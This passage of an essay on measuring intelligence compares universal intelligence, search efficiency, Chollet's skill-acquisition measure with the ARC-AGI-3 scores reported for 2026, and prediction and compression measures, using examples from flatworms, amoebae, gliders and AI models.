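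Another option is to agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes a "Schelling point", a choice that people would converge on because they expect others to make it too. Everyone could then calculate the same scores, much as an agreed metre lets everyone report the same lengths. However, switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, unlike switching from metres to feet, which keeps lengths in the same order.

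Legg and Veness suggest that if we choose a complicated machine, it should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. This seems to me the most useful kind of machine for comparing a flatworm with a robot, but the score would measure success in worlds like ours and so would be less universal.

Excluding some environments also helps. In an ergodic environment, an agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. Leike and Hutter note that in a large class of these environments, an agent like AIXI eventually does as well as possible whatever weights it started with, provided that it looks further and further ahead. The threat no longer works because no punishment lasts forever. But mistakes in real environments are often permanent, as when a fish eats a flatworm. The restriction also helps AIXI without fixing the score,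 because two imperfect agents can still change places when the weights change, as A and B did.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more reduces the harm from a bad prior. This improves the agent, but it too leaves open how a tester should weight lists against logic.

### Resources and rewards

In this framework, the environment waits for the agent to move, so a program that takes a century over each action gets the same score as one that makes the same choices in a second. Legg and Hutter defend this by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. They regard efficiency as important but separate from intelligence.

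They make a similar reply to an objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. If such a table did well in a huge range of environments, they wouldn't care how it worked. Leike and Hutter prove that when rewards far in the future have little weight, a long enough table of AIXI's first moves scores almost as well as AIXI.

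Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that ignoring time makes intelligence look easier to build than it is, since a designer could use exhaustive search. Legg and Hutter's answer works for defining what an agent can eventually achieve, but it works less well for a flatworm, whose food may drift away while it decides. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) takes resources into account by scoring a system on a finite list of weighted tasks and relating the result to the energy its hardware uses. This score is easy to calculate, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

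Another problem is that natural environments don't give organisms such as flatworms explicit rewards. Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that a more accurate framework would have a separate goal system that looks at the state of the world and decides what reward to give. For simplicity, they make this system part of the environment. They don't make it part of the agent because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

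An experimenter can act as an animal's goal system by rewarding it with food. Legg and Hutter remark that with a seemingly more natural reward, such as survival or number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. For a glider in the Game of Life, an observer would have to invent the reward, and the score would depend entirely on that choice. Legg and Hutter's score doesn't apply to such patterns, which they would probably accept, since they hold that an agent without a goal has no observable intelligence. Measures based on prediction or compression might apply, because they need no rewards.

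### The anytime test

The formula covers infinitely many environments, with unlimited rounds in each, and uses a complexity that nobody can compute. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe explain why taking a random sample of environments, stopping after a while and estimating the complexity would make a poor test.

The sample would consist mostly of trivial environments. By one estimate, the 16 or so simplest would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with very simple tasks would do badly. Many environments would also be useless because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Choosing only complex environments doesn't solve this, since a complex environment can still be easy, for example when its difficult part comes only after a long sequence of actions that hardly any agent will try.

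They therefore require an environment to be reward-sensitive, which means that at every point the agent can still affect its future reward. It must also be balanced, with rewards from −1 to 1 and an expected total of zero for an agent that acts at random. In one of their examples, a white ball and a black ball are in two of three cells, and each cell has a button. The button for the white ball's cell gives a reward of 1, the button for the black ball's cell gives −1, and the other gives 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses the first button averages 0.5, one that always presses the second averages −0.25, and one that presses at random averages zero. A robot that looks for the white ball and presses its button would average 1. The same test could work for an ape, with zero, one or two bananas as the three rewards.

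One way to make an environment's complexity computable is to add the logarithm of its longest response time to the length of its program, and limit the number of rounds. This builds on a measure by Leonid Levin, which also underlies the earlier C-test. In the C-test, people continue series such as a, d, g, j, where the answer is m, and their results correlated well with IQ. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) presents a C-test referenced to large language models. But a C-test can't measure exploration or planning, because the test-taker doesn't act on an environment.

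Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted their test to adapt to whoever is taking it. A slow or simple agent needs easy environments, while a brilliant one needs hard environments and enough time to learn them. Testers can't set the right difficulty and time in advance for an unknown creature, so the test adjusts both as it runs. They call it an anytime test because the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate, which improves with more time.

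Including physical time let an agent cheat by acting quickly at random until it happened to be ahead, then stopping to keep its good average. To prevent this, the scoring rule gradually discards the most recent rewards if the agent stops acting, and the agent's score slowly falls to zero.

### Sampling random programs

Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They chose a tiny programming language called BF as the reference machine and generated programs at random, symbol by symbol. This made longer programs rarer, so they didn't have to calculate any complexities. Each program served as an environment that read the agent's actions and printed a reward and an observation. They allowed each program 1,000 steps of computation per round and discarded those that exceeded this limit. They ran every program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting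 at random would score zero.

They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 sampled programs. With 100,000 rounds per program, the agents ranked in the expected order. The random agent scored lowest, followed by one that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much each action is worth in each situation. A practical approximation of AIXI scored highest, but it learned slowly and lost its lead in shorter runs. Giving it more computation for planning consistently raised its score.

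Very simple environments were less of a problem than Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's estimate suggests. After Legg and Veness removed the useless programs, just under 40% of the remaining programs had ten symbols or fewer, and many with around 30 symbols looked incomprehensible to them.

The results also stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. This is encouraging, but all these machines were variants of BF, which they call a single data point, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a change as large as the one from Lisp to Prolog.

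Their zero also differs from the original one. In Legg and Hutter's formula, a score of zero would mean no reward in any environment, and even a random agent scores higher. Suppose a random agent would score 0.05 in the example with A and B. On the Lisp-like machine, A's score is 1.3 times B's if we measure from zero, and 1.6 times B's if we measure from the random agent's score. So even with the reference machine fixed, how many times more intelligent A is than B depends on which zero we choose.

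### People against Q-learning

This line of work produced the prototype on which people failed to beat a simple program. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) compared Q-learning with 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department on the same exercises. The exercises came from a simplified version of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test that was not adaptive and did not measure speed.

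Each exercise took place in a small network of cells, which people saw as coloured squares on a screen. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved around it by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. Good left positive rewards in the cells it visited, and Evil left negative ones. The test-taker could see both characters but had to work out which was which, and then where Good would go next. The symbols were neutral because a suggestive one, such as a skull for Evil, would have helped the humans. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each, with 350 moves in total.

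On a scale from −1 to 1, Q-learning averaged 0.259 (standard deviation 0.122) and the people averaged 0.237 (standard deviation 0.150). The difference between the averages was not statistically significant. Both scored lower on more complex patterns. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the sequence of moves, and the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

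The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning on environments of this kind and kept the best, which gave the program an advantage. The sample was also small. But Insa-Cabrera and colleagues doubted that longer exercises would put people ahead. Q-learning needs many rounds to learn, so extra time might help it more than it would help people, who already found some of the patterns very difficult.

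They blamed the choice of environments, because weighting by simplicity produces mostly small, repetitive worlds that don't allow rich interaction. They wanted future tests to give more weight to worlds where an agent can build on earlier knowledge, interact with other agents and encounter surroundings that react to it, unlike Good and Evil, which never reacted to anything.

Legg and Veness offered another explanation. The exercises didn't come from a universal reference machine, and the characters followed random sequences, which suit algorithms better than people. If they are right, the experiment counts against this prototype more than against universal intelligence. But Legg and Hutter had wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning programs, since much of the human brain specialises in handling information from our senses. People may be poor at most computable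 environments and very good at the few that resemble Earth. Giving more weight to environments where people do well would then produce a more believable ranking, but it would also build our opinion of human intelligence into the score.

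## Intelligence as efficiency in search and learning

A padlock with three digits has 1,000 combinations. Someone who tries them in order will open it after about 500 tries on average, while someone who can feel each dial catch may need only five. If opening the lock earns the same reward whenever it happens, both people get the same score under Legg and Hutter's formula, which adds up rewards regardless of when they arrive.

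Another way to measure intelligence is by how few resources a system uses to reach a goal or learn a skill. Researchers disagree about whether to count attempts, time, energy or practice.

### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, compare an organism's cost of reaching a goal with the cost of blind search. Search efficiency is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio:

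search efficiency = log10(expected cost of blind search / expected cost for the agent)

For the padlock, the ratio is 500 to 5, or 100, so the score is 2. A score of 0 means the agent does no better than chance, and each extra point means it reaches the goal ten times more efficiently.

To work out either cost, we first have to describe the problem. Chis-Ciure and Levin do this with a problem space, an idea they adapted from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 theory of human problem-solving. It has five parts:

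- the states the system can be in, including the starting states and the goals
- the moves that lead from one state to another, each with a cost
- the constraints that make some moves impossible
- an evaluation of how good each state is for the system
- the horizon, which is how many steps ahead the system looks

The blind searcher picks at random among the possible moves. It must search the same problem space as the agent, and each move must use the same resources for both.

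Chis-Ciure and Levin also want the scores for the stages of a task to add up to the score for the whole. This works only if multiplying the stages' ratios of blind to skilled effort gives the ratio for the whole task. They state this condition, but many tasks don't meet it. For example, opening two padlocks that each score 2, one after the other, takes 1,000 blind tries or 10 skilled ones, so the score for the pair is also 2, not 4.

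### An amoeba and a flatworm

Chis-Ciure and Levin's simpler example is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal towards food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. Without a signal the cell wanders, spreading at a rate, D, measured in experiments at 30 to 40 square micrometres per minute. They estimate the time for a blind search as the distance squared divided by D, which gives 250 to 333 minutes, or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. They estimate that a cell following the signal takes about 100 seconds. The blind search therefore takes 150 to 200 times as long, which gives a search efficiency of 2.2 to 2.3.

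The other example is flatworms kept in water containing barium chloride, which blocks certain channels in their cells. Within three days, about 83% of the worms lose their heads. By day 37, they have grown new, normal-looking heads that tolerate barium. About 2,700 of the worm's 138,026 known gene sequences differ in activity between the new heads and ordinary ones.

Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that a worm becomes tolerant by changing the right ten of those 2,700 genes. There are about 5.6 × 10^27 ways to choose ten. They assume that each of the worm's roughly 100,000 stem cells tries a new set every 30 hours, the time a cell takes to divide. Trying every set would take 6 × 10^27 seconds, which is more than ten billion times the age of the universe. The worm needs 37 days, or 3.2 × 10^6 seconds, so its search efficiency is about 21.

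Both calculations measure cost in seconds, although Chis-Ciure and Levin would like to express it in units of physical work, such as joules.

### How far the scores move

The flatworm's score depends almost entirely on the supposition about ten genes, which doesn't come from an experiment. If we keep the other numbers and change only the list of possibilities, we get very different results:

| What the blind searcher has to find | Search efficiency |
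|---|---|
| The right two of 2,700 genes | 0.1 |
| The right three of 2,700 | 3 |
| Any of a trillion workable sets of ten from 2,700 | 9 |
| The right ten of 2,700 (the original) | 21 |
| The right ten of 2,700, each turned up or down correctly | 24 |
| The right ten of all 138,026 sequences | 38 |

If two genes are enough, blind search tries every pair in 46 days, only slightly longer than the worm takes. The worm's behavior is the same in every row.

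The amoeba's score changes less, but for similar reasons. The formula gives roughly the time a wandering cell needs to get 100 micrometres away in any direction, which is much easier than finding food. Suppose the food is a patch 20 micrometres across in the middle of a round dish, and the cell starts 100 micrometres from the centre. In a dish 2 millimetres across, a cell wandering at random would take about two million seconds on average to find the patch, and the score would be 4.3. In a dish 2 centimetres across, the score would be 6.3.

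The 100 seconds may also be too short. Chis-Ciure and Levin say elsewhere that the amoeba pushes out a bulge of about 3 micrometres every 15 seconds. At that pace the trip would take about 500 seconds, which would lower the original score to about 1.5.

They anticipate much of this. They say that the score is only as good as its model of blind search. In a piece of brain tissue with 10,000 neurons, for example, a blind searcher could search through connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of spikes. They see it as a virtue that researchers who use the measure have to state such choices openly and can see how much each one matters. They also argue that chance is a neutral standard, since using it doesn't assume that intelligence has to look human. To the complaint that organisms obviously beat blind search, they reply that putting a number on the difference makes the claim testable.

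This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't justify comparing 21 with 2, because nobody has a rule for choosing equally detailed problem spaces for a worm's genes and an amoeba's path.

The measure also gives a surprisingly high score to a glider in the Game of Life, which moves one cell diagonally every four time steps. Suppose its goal is 100 cells ahead. A walker that moved forwards or backwards at random along the same diagonal would take 10,000 moves on average to get that far from its starting point, but the glider takes 100. Its search efficiency is therefore 2, about the same as the amoeba's. With a goal 1,000 cells ahead, its efficiency would be 3.

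Chis-Ciure and Levin could reply that they define intelligence as reaching goals despite unforeseen obstacles. If we moved the goal, the amoeba could turn towards it but the glider would never reach it. Averaging the cost over many goal positions would get rid of the glider's score and should probably be part of the measure, but their two calculations don't include it.

### Skill-acquisition efficiency

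A flatworm may recover from barium quickly because it inherited a useful response to some other disturbance. Its search efficiency score includes the full benefit of anything it inherited. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet proposed a measure that accounts for this kind of head start.

Chollet argued that skill is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can buy it, either by building in knowledge or by supplying huge amounts of practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Leaving out some weights and averages, the score for learning one task to a given standard is

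generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

All three terms are fractions of the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program that the system's initial state already provides. Experience is the share that the system gets from practice, not counting what it already had. Generalisation difficulty is the share that would still be missing from the best possible solution to the practice examples alone.

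Suppose the shortest program that plays a certain game well is 1,000 bits long, and solving the practice levels provides at most 400 of those bits, so the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. One learner starts with 100 relevant bits and gets 300 from practice, so it scores 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Another starts with 700 and gets 100 from practice, so it scores 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The first learner needed more practice, but it is twice as intelligent by this measure because it started with much less relevant information.

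This seems closer to what people mean by intelligence than search efficiency does. But the lengths are Kolmogorov complexities, which nobody can compute, and we can't count how many bits a person or an AI model already knows about a game.

Chollet's practical solution was to write puzzles that need only knowledge nearly all humans share, such as that objects persist and can collide. In his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds on ARC-AGI-2.

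### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. On each turn, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys or select a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The Foundation made 135 games and published 25 of them. It rejected levels that a random player could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some luck on the first level. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

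In these games, efficiency means taking few actions. If a person completes a level in h actions and an AI model takes a, the model's score for the level is (h/a)². A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%. One that took ten times as many would score 1%, but to save money, the Foundation stops a model at five times the human number of actions.

The Foundation sets h to the median number of actions taken by the people who completed the level. It caps h/a at 1.15 so that a model can't get an enormous score by finding a loophole. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the total and the last for 5/15. A model that completes only some of the levels can't score more than their share of the total, however few actions it took.

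These rules are sensible but partly arbitrary. At launch, the rules compared a model with the second-best of the ten players and gave no credit for beating that person, as The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The newer rules are in the April version of the Foundation's paper.

Squaring can change which model ranks higher. Suppose one model matches the human on every level of one game and fails another completely. A second model completes both games but always takes 1.5 times as many actions as the human. The first model scores 50% with or without squaring, while the second scores 44% with it and 67% without it. The Foundation squares the ratio to distinguish more clearly between models that are nearly as efficient as people and models that are much less efficient.

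### The rise in 2026

No frontier model reached 1% at launch. By November, the best were far above that:

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
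| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives it as 81.2%, from results the Foundation released on December 4.

Much of the rise from 0.5% to 79% came from models completing levels that earlier models couldn't, so it doesn't mean that models became 158 times as efficient. Because of the limit on actions, a model usually earns at least 4% for any level it completes, so a model that averages 0.5% failed nearly every level. For example, a model would score about 0.5% if it matched a person's efficiency on the first level of one game in 13 and completed no other levels.

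AI models have also become efficient. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* reports that it used 51.7% fewer on average.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 played in the spring. The models often noticed what an action did but failed to work out how the whole game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth move how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but it never realised that it had to line up the container first. The models also mistook new games for old ones like Tetris and Breakout. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of its situation.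 This looks like a real improvement in learning unfamiliar games.

#### Memory between moves

However, the score depends heavily on the setup. The standard setup lets GPT-6 Astra carry forward notes that it selects. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that they still fit, which raised the model's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

In July, the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but rules out software written for this test. The distinction seems right to me. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, but we wouldn't conclude that they were slow to learn.

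Software written for the test can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the published games from 13% to 95%. The Foundation doesn't count scores on those games, because designers can prepare for them. To show this, it released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves.

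#### Training and thinking

The count of actions starts when a model first sees a game, so it leaves out everything the model learned before then. Chollet's formula would have counted that learning against the model. The Foundation suspects that developers, intentionally or not, trained models on large numbers of puzzles like those in its earlier tests. It noticed that Gemini 3 used the tests' own number code for colours, such as 3 for green, even though the instructions didn't mention it.

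Keeping most of the games secret, and making them different from the published ones, reduces this problem. But a model could still have practised on thousands of other unfamiliar games, and the human players had decades of experience with games and physical objects. We can't tell how much of the rise from 0.5% to 79% came from a better ability to learn and how much from better preparation.

Reasoning time is also not counted, so a model can think for an hour before pressing a key without penalty. GPT-6 Astra's best run on the standard setup cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each. The Foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or less than $21 per game. So although GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than people did, it cost more per game.

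Thinking more before each move made GPT-6 Astra cheaper to run, because it needed fewer moves. At medium effort on the standard setup, it cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots cost alongside score and calls the relationship between them a key measure of efficiency.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 means roughly human efficiency, so the test can't measure growth much beyond that. The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Its scores won't be comparable to those on ARC-AGI-3, just as ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't comparable to those on ARC-AGI-2.

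### Charging for survival, energy and information

Two proposals from 2026 count resources that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, extend Chollet's idea to living things with a measure called viability-corrected skill acquisition. They divide the improvement in a skill by what it took to acquire, including data, energy, time and the growth of any new structures. Improvement counts only while the system remains viable (roughly, able to stay alive), so an animal that learned quickly by starving itself would score low.

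Energy and time have different units, so we can't add them directly. López-Díaz and Gershenson divide each by a reference amount, then take a weighted average. The weights matter as much here as they do for universal intelligence. Suppose a robot and a rat improve equally at a maze. The robot uses half the reference time and twice the reference energy, while the rat uses twice the reference time and half the reference energy. If time gets 80% of the weight, the robot's average is 0.8 and the rat's is 1.7, so the robot scores about twice as high. If energy gets 80%, the averages are swapped and the rat scores about twice as high.

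López-Díaz and Gershenson therefore ask researchers to fix the weights in advance and publish every cost separately. They propose using the score alongside other measures of agency. To apply it to an AI agent, someone would also have to define what it means for the agent to stay viable, since engineers keep its computers running.

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) uses physics to avoid choosing weights. It divides the useful work an agent causes by the amount of information the agent processes irreversibly, as when a computer erases a bit. The unit is joules per nat, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. Work includes the later effects of an action, but not events that would have happened anyway. A system that causes no useful work scores zero, so the measure appears to be a ratio scale.

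The problem is that simple devices can score very high. A thermostat that turns on a 10-kilowatt furnace for ten minutes causes the release of six million joules of heat. If we describe the thermostat as a switch with two positions, it erases about two bits by turning on and off again, which gives it a score of more than four million joules per nat. A mathematician writing a proof uses an enormous amount of information but does very little work of this kind, since the proof only requires moving a pencil.

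Fagan has a version that counts only work towards a specified goal, but heating the room is the thermostat's goal, so that work still counts. We could lower the thermostat's score by counting what happens to every electron in the switch. Fagan accepts that the score depends on the level of description and on where we draw the agent's boundary. He proposes choosing both to make the agent as efficient as possible while keeping the distinctions it needs, which would seem to favour the simple description of the thermostat.

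Another problem is that the score depends on hardware. A computer that erased fewer bits while producing the same behaviour would score higher, and its score would grow without limit as it approached fully reversible operation. This would be useful for comparing the efficiency of machines, but an engineer could double a program's measured intelligence without changing what the program does.

### Different goals and baselines

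Efficiency is easy to compare when agents pursue the same goal and we measure the same resource. If one agent solves a game in 25 actions and another takes 50, the first is twice as efficient, whatever baseline we choose for blind search. When the goals differ, the comparison depends on that baseline.

Suppose blind search takes 10,000 actions on one level and a billion on another, while a person takes 50 on each and an AI model takes 25. The search efficiencies are:

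| | Easier for blind search | Harder for blind search |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| AI model | 2.6 | 7.6 |

The model leads by 0.3 on both levels, because 0.3 is the logarithm of 2. Changing the baseline adds the same amount to both scores on a level, so the difference between them stays the same. On a single problem, search efficiency is therefore an interval scale if the baseline can be chosen freely. Saying that the model is 13% more intelligent on one level and 4% more on the other would be the same mistake as saying that 60 degrees Celsius is twice as hot as 30.

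The flatworm and the amoeba face different problems, so changing the baseline for one doesn't change it for the other. With two genes instead of ten, the worm's score falls from far above the amoeba's to below it. The scores therefore can't even be used to rank the two organisms unless someone can justify the problem spaces independently.

ARC-AGI-3 uses people as a common reference point for AI models, so it is much better than search efficiency for measuring how close models are to people. But a level that people solve quickly doesn't necessarily require little intelligence. Humans have excellent built-in knowledge of objects and movement, and a test normalised to another animal could reward quite different abilities.

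One can meaningfully claim that the number of actions AI needs for a fixed set of games will halve every year, because a count of actions has a true zero. But this claim covers only those games. To extend it to intelligence in general, someone would have to show the same halving on other tasks, including ones that developers didn't have in mind when they trained the model.

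## Intelligence as prediction and compression

Counting a player's actions is useful only if we know what the player is trying to do. Legg and Hutter's score requires a reward, and search efficiency requires a target. All three are therefore hard to use on a system with no obvious goal, such as a glider in the Game of Life or a program that labels photographs. Some researchers instead score a system by how well it predicts, or by how many different things it can do for its size. Neither approach seems to require a goal, so they hope to use the same measure for animals, simulations and machines.

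*Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Gamez, 2021) gives several reasons to leave rewards out of a measure of intelligence. Two equally intelligent agents may both work out how to move a heavy rock 50 metres, but only the one strong enough to move it gets the reward. People also find drinking beer and watching Netflix very rewarding, though neither takes much intelligence. Inside a computer, a variable called "reward" is only a number, which a program could increase without doing anything in its environment.

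Legg and Hutter avoid the last objection by putting the reward in the environment, so that the agent can't set it. The rock is a harder problem for them, because their score depends on everything between the plan and the result, including muscles.

Prediction is a natural replacement because a perfect predictor would know the result of every possible action and could find the best plan for any goal. IQ tests also give the idea some support. Chen quotes Gamez's observation that many of their questions involve predicting the next item in a series of numbers or shapes.

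Prediction is also closely linked to compression, because better predictions allow smaller files. If a program gives a probability of 1/2 to the letter that comes next, a file can record that letter in about one bit. If the program gives it only 1/8, the letter takes three bits. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) credits Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado with the idea of intelligence as the ability to compress, though they thought the connection needed more work.

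### Scoring an agent's predictions

Gamez compares each agent's predictions with its own later internal states, such as its sensor readings, because it would be unfair to test an agent on something it can't sense. In Gamez's example, a person, a dog and a small robot are in the same room. The dog notices smells that the person misses, the person sees colours that the dog can't, and the robot senses only how far away things are.

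Two situations count as different only if they lead to different internal states. For an agent that can't detect colour, a light that flashes red and then green is the same as one that flashes green and then red. The tester puts the agent in every situation it can tell apart, or a representative sample of them, and calculates the score in four steps:

1. Record the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible values of each internal state at each future time.
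2. Compare them with the probabilities of what actually happens. The match is 1 minus the Hellinger distance, √(Σ(√p − √q)²)/√2, where p is the predicted probability of each value and q is the actual one. The match is 1 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 if they don't overlap at all.
3. Add up the matches for all the internal states, times and situations.
4. Multiply the total by K/L, where L is the length of the predictions written out in full and K is their length after compression.

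Suppose a sensor can report a wall, an empty square or a reward, and there is a wall. An agent that has no information and gives each option a probability of 1/3 has a match of 0.35. An agent that gives the wall a probability of 90% has a match of 0.77, and one that gives it 100% has a match of 1.

Multiplying by K/L gives less credit for easy predictions. If an engineer adds a second camera that always shows the same picture as the first, the robot makes twice as many correct predictions. But the predictions still compress to about the same length, so K/L roughly halves and the score barely changes.

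Gamez makes a similar adjustment when combining environments. The tester adds the scores, then multiplies the sum by a factor equal to the compressed length of all the environments together divided by the sum of their separate compressed lengths. An agent that scores 10 in each of two identical mazes gets a total of about 10, because the factor is about 1/2. If the mazes have almost nothing in common, the factor is close to 1 and the total is close to 20.

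The ignorant agent's 0.35 is like the marks a student gets by guessing on a multiple-choice test. Gamez suggests subtracting the score expected from random guessing. The ignorant agent would then get 0, the 90% agent 0.42 and the certain one 0.65. This seems fairer, but the certain agent now scores 1.5 times as much as the 90% agent instead of 1.3 times. An agent that was certain the square was empty would get −0.35, and it isn't clear what negative intelligence would mean.

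Another suggested change is to take the logarithm of the total, which could otherwise become enormous for a large system in a complicated environment. Two agents that scored 1,000 and 1,000,000 would then score 3 and 6. *P* (Gamez, 2025) presents a revised measure as a starting point for ranking humans, animals and AIs on a single ratio scale. Such a scale requires deciding whether to take the logarithm, because the second agent would be a thousand times as intelligent as the first without it, but only twice as intelligent with it.

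### The maze and the time series

The first agent that Gamez measured moved through simulated mazes made of walls, empty squares and rewards. It could sense the contents of its own square and the squares in front and to either side, and it could turn or jump forward. It used its past experience to predict what it would sense after each move. If it had no relevant experience, it gave every possibility the same probability.

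To find the right answers, the program first switched off the agent's learning and tried every move from every square. It then switched learning back on and recalculated the score as the agent explored. Gamez calls this score crystallised intelligence, psychologists' term for stored knowledge. He calls its rate of change fluid intelligence, a term that usually means the ability to solve new problems. The program could calculate both as the simulation ran, and the paper plots them over time.

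Once an agent can predict everything in a maze, its score stops rising, so by this definition its fluid intelligence there drops to zero, even if it learned the maze faster than any other agent.

Gamez tested the revised measure on an agent in a virtual maze and another that made predictions about time-series data. Both experiments showed that the calculation is practical for small systems. Comparing a dog with a chatbot would be much harder, because a tester would have to find the predictions inside each.

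### Outputs per bit of description

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, doesn't require a system to make predictions at all. He defines intelligence density as

log N / C

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce in response to different inputs, and C is the length of its description, including any stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. Formally, the Kolmogorov complexity of each stays about the same when the other is given.

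A rock scores about zero because it responds in much the same way to everything. Choi argues that relabelling the rock's physical states, as Putnam did, can't create independent outputs. A river also scores about zero, since anyone who knows how water flows down a 30-degree slope can predict how it will flow down a 31-degree one.

A logic gate has two possible outputs and takes about four bits to describe, so its density is log2 2/4, or 0.25. Choi's main examples are ways of multiplying:

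| System | N | C in bits | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of products, 10 × 10 | 100 | 700 | 0.01 |
| Table of products, 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 70,000 | 0.0002 |
| Program, one-digit numbers | 100 | 800 | 0.008 |
| Program, 100-digit numbers | 10^200 | 800 | 0.8 |
| Program, 1,000-digit numbers | 10^2,000 | 800 | 8 |

(Choi gives 0.00005 for the larger table, but his own inputs come to 0.0002.)

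A multiplication table's density falls towards zero as it grows, because every new product needs its own entry. The program consists of the small table and about 100 bits of rules for carrying digits. It stays the same size however long the numbers are, so its density grows without limit. Choi says a system like this "knows" multiplication.

A circuit that adds two n-bit numbers is in between. It can take 2^(2n) pairs of numbers, so log2 N is 2n, but its description also grows with n because a wider adder needs more gates. If each extra bit of width takes 50 bits to describe, the density is 2n/(50n), or 0.04, at any width. Choi concludes that the circuit computes sums without knowing addition.

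The individual figures are rough. Choi counts possible outputs for the gate but possible inputs for the adder. If he counted the gate's four possible inputs, its density would be 0.5. This doesn't affect which densities rise and which fall.

What counts as a description matters more. An engineer could describe the adder as "the circuit for one bit, repeated n times". Only the number n gets longer as the adder gets wider, so by this description its density would grow without limit too. A short program could likewise generate the whole table of products. Choi's results therefore require measuring the size of each system as built, not the length of the shortest program that would produce it.

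### Block's lookup table

Choi's measure gives a score near zero to Ned Block's giant table of replies, which Legg and Hutter would count as intelligent if it did well in enough environments. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible conversations of 100 words. If the table stores a 100-word reply to each, at about 1,300 bits per reply, it needs about 10^403 bits. Dividing the logarithm of N, about 1,300, by this size gives a density of about 10^−400.

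One reason to look inside a system is that a test can include only so many questions, and knowing how the system works can help us predict how it will do on the rest. The 100 × 100 table and the multiplication program give the same answers to every question up to 100 × 100, but only the program can answer 743 × 862. Choi also points out that there are infinitely many sums to ask about, so no finite table could cope with unrestricted conversation.

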